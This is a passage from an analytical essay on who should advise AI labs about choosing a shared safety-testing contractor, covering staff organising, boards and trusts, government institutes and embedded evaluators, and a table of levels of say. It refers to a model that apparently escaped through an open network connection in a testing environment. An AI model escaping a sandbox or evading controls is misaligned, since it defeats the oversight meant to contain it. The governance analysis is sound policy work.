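The blog Astral Codex Ten makes a similar argument about American labs, suggesting that their staff could organise without a recognised union. American law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, which could include whistleblower protection and the staffing of safety teams. Employees who strike over something else can lose that protection, but the blog predicts that labs would avoid firing researchers who are hard to replace. It suggests that staff could set a deadline for labs to keep their September promises about embedded evaluators.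 Such a group could even help a well-meaning lab, because outsiders would have more reason to believe its promises if staff were prepared to enforce them.

That leverage may not last. According to the same blog, AI could start to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October, which suggests that scarce skills don't always protect researchers. And a testing contract would be hard to present as a matter of working conditions unless the contractor was replacing the lab's own staff.

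### Boards, trusts and outside experts

Directors have more power than anyone else a lab might consult. They can demand documents, refuse a contract and dismiss the chief executive. In 2024 OpenAI said its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But neither that arrangement nor the White House accord expressly requires executives to consult directors before choosing a tester.

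Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They can elect and remove some of its directors, and the arrangement was designed so that they would eventually choose a majority. They also have a right to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company, but a contract with a small testing firm would be unlikely to qualify. The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy required the board to consult the Trust, not just notify it, before changing the policy. Extending this duty to the first use of a new contractor for high-risk tests would be a small step.

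Directors and trustees can act only on what executives tell them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on whether their published policies provide for an executive in charge of risk, and the median score was zero. Seven scored zero on internal audit, which would give directors a source of information besides the managers who want the contract. According to the study, it is also often unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The scores cover only written policies, so the companies' actual practice may be better.

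Government institutes would bring more technical knowledge. The British and American institutes already test models for several labs, and they could notice that many of their partners use the same contractor. They can't order a lab to change its plans, and a lab doesn't have to consult them about its other testers. The British institute would also be an awkward adviser on Irregular, because the firm helped build some of the institute's tests.

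Embedded evaluators could raise a concern earlier, since they talk to staff while plans are still changing. METR's freedom to publish would give its objections some force at Anthropic, although the announced terms do not require Anthropic to consult METR before hiring another tester. METR might also have a conflict of interest in giving such advice, because it would be judging organisations that do similar work. It should probably comment on the security of a contractor's network and leave the choice between qualified contractors to someone else.

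### Choosing the shared contractor again

Suppose each of the four labs had consulted an adviser at the start of 2026 before giving Irregular another model with reduced safeguards. The adviser would have read documents saying that the tests ran offline, because both the labs and Irregular believed it. No employee, director or government expert could have learned about the open connection from those documents. If everyone put the risk at 2%, the modelled lab would have gone ahead, and a veto holder with the same information would probably have allowed it.

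Only a test of the network could have revealed the fault. An adviser might have prompted one by asking how anyone knew the network was closed. A security engineer at one of the labs seems most likely to have asked this, and the British institute might have too. But the institute misjudged internet access in its own tests that summer, so even a well-qualified adviser could have overlooked the question.

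A single consultation before the contract may also have come too early to catch the fault. None of the companies has said when the connection first opened, and Irregular's network may have been sound when a lab hired the firm and become faulty later. In that case, the adviser would have needed to recommend a test before every run, or the lab would have had to consult again whenever Irregular changed the environment.

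After July the labs knew about the fault and had to decide whether to go back to Irregular, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The table compares this decision with the earlier one under each level of say.

| Level of say | Early 2026, when nobody knew of the fault | After July, when the labs knew |
|---|---|---|
| Being told | A regulator that heard from all four labs could have seen that they shared a contractor, but not that its network was open | It could have seen which labs were going back |
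| Being consulted | An adviser might have asked for proof that the network was closed | An adviser could have asked for the total number of incidents and evidence of the repair |
| A duty to seek agreement | The lab might have offered a network test to win support | The lab might have agreed to wait for an outside inspection |
| Delay and court review | There would have been time for a test, but a court would probably have found the choice reasonable | A court could have asked why the lab went back without evidence of the repair |
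| A veto | The holder would probably have approved an experienced, well-funded firm | The holder could have refused until an inspector had tested the network |

A veto would have added little to the first decision. It could have made a difference to the second, but so could consultation, because the gaps in Irregular's public report were obvious by then. An adviser could have told the lab to wait until an outside engineer had tested the network, which might have taken a week or two.

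The lab could have refused, for instance because a release was close and no other contractor was ready. If it had refused and another model had then escaped through the same kind of fault, the lab would have found it very hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident.
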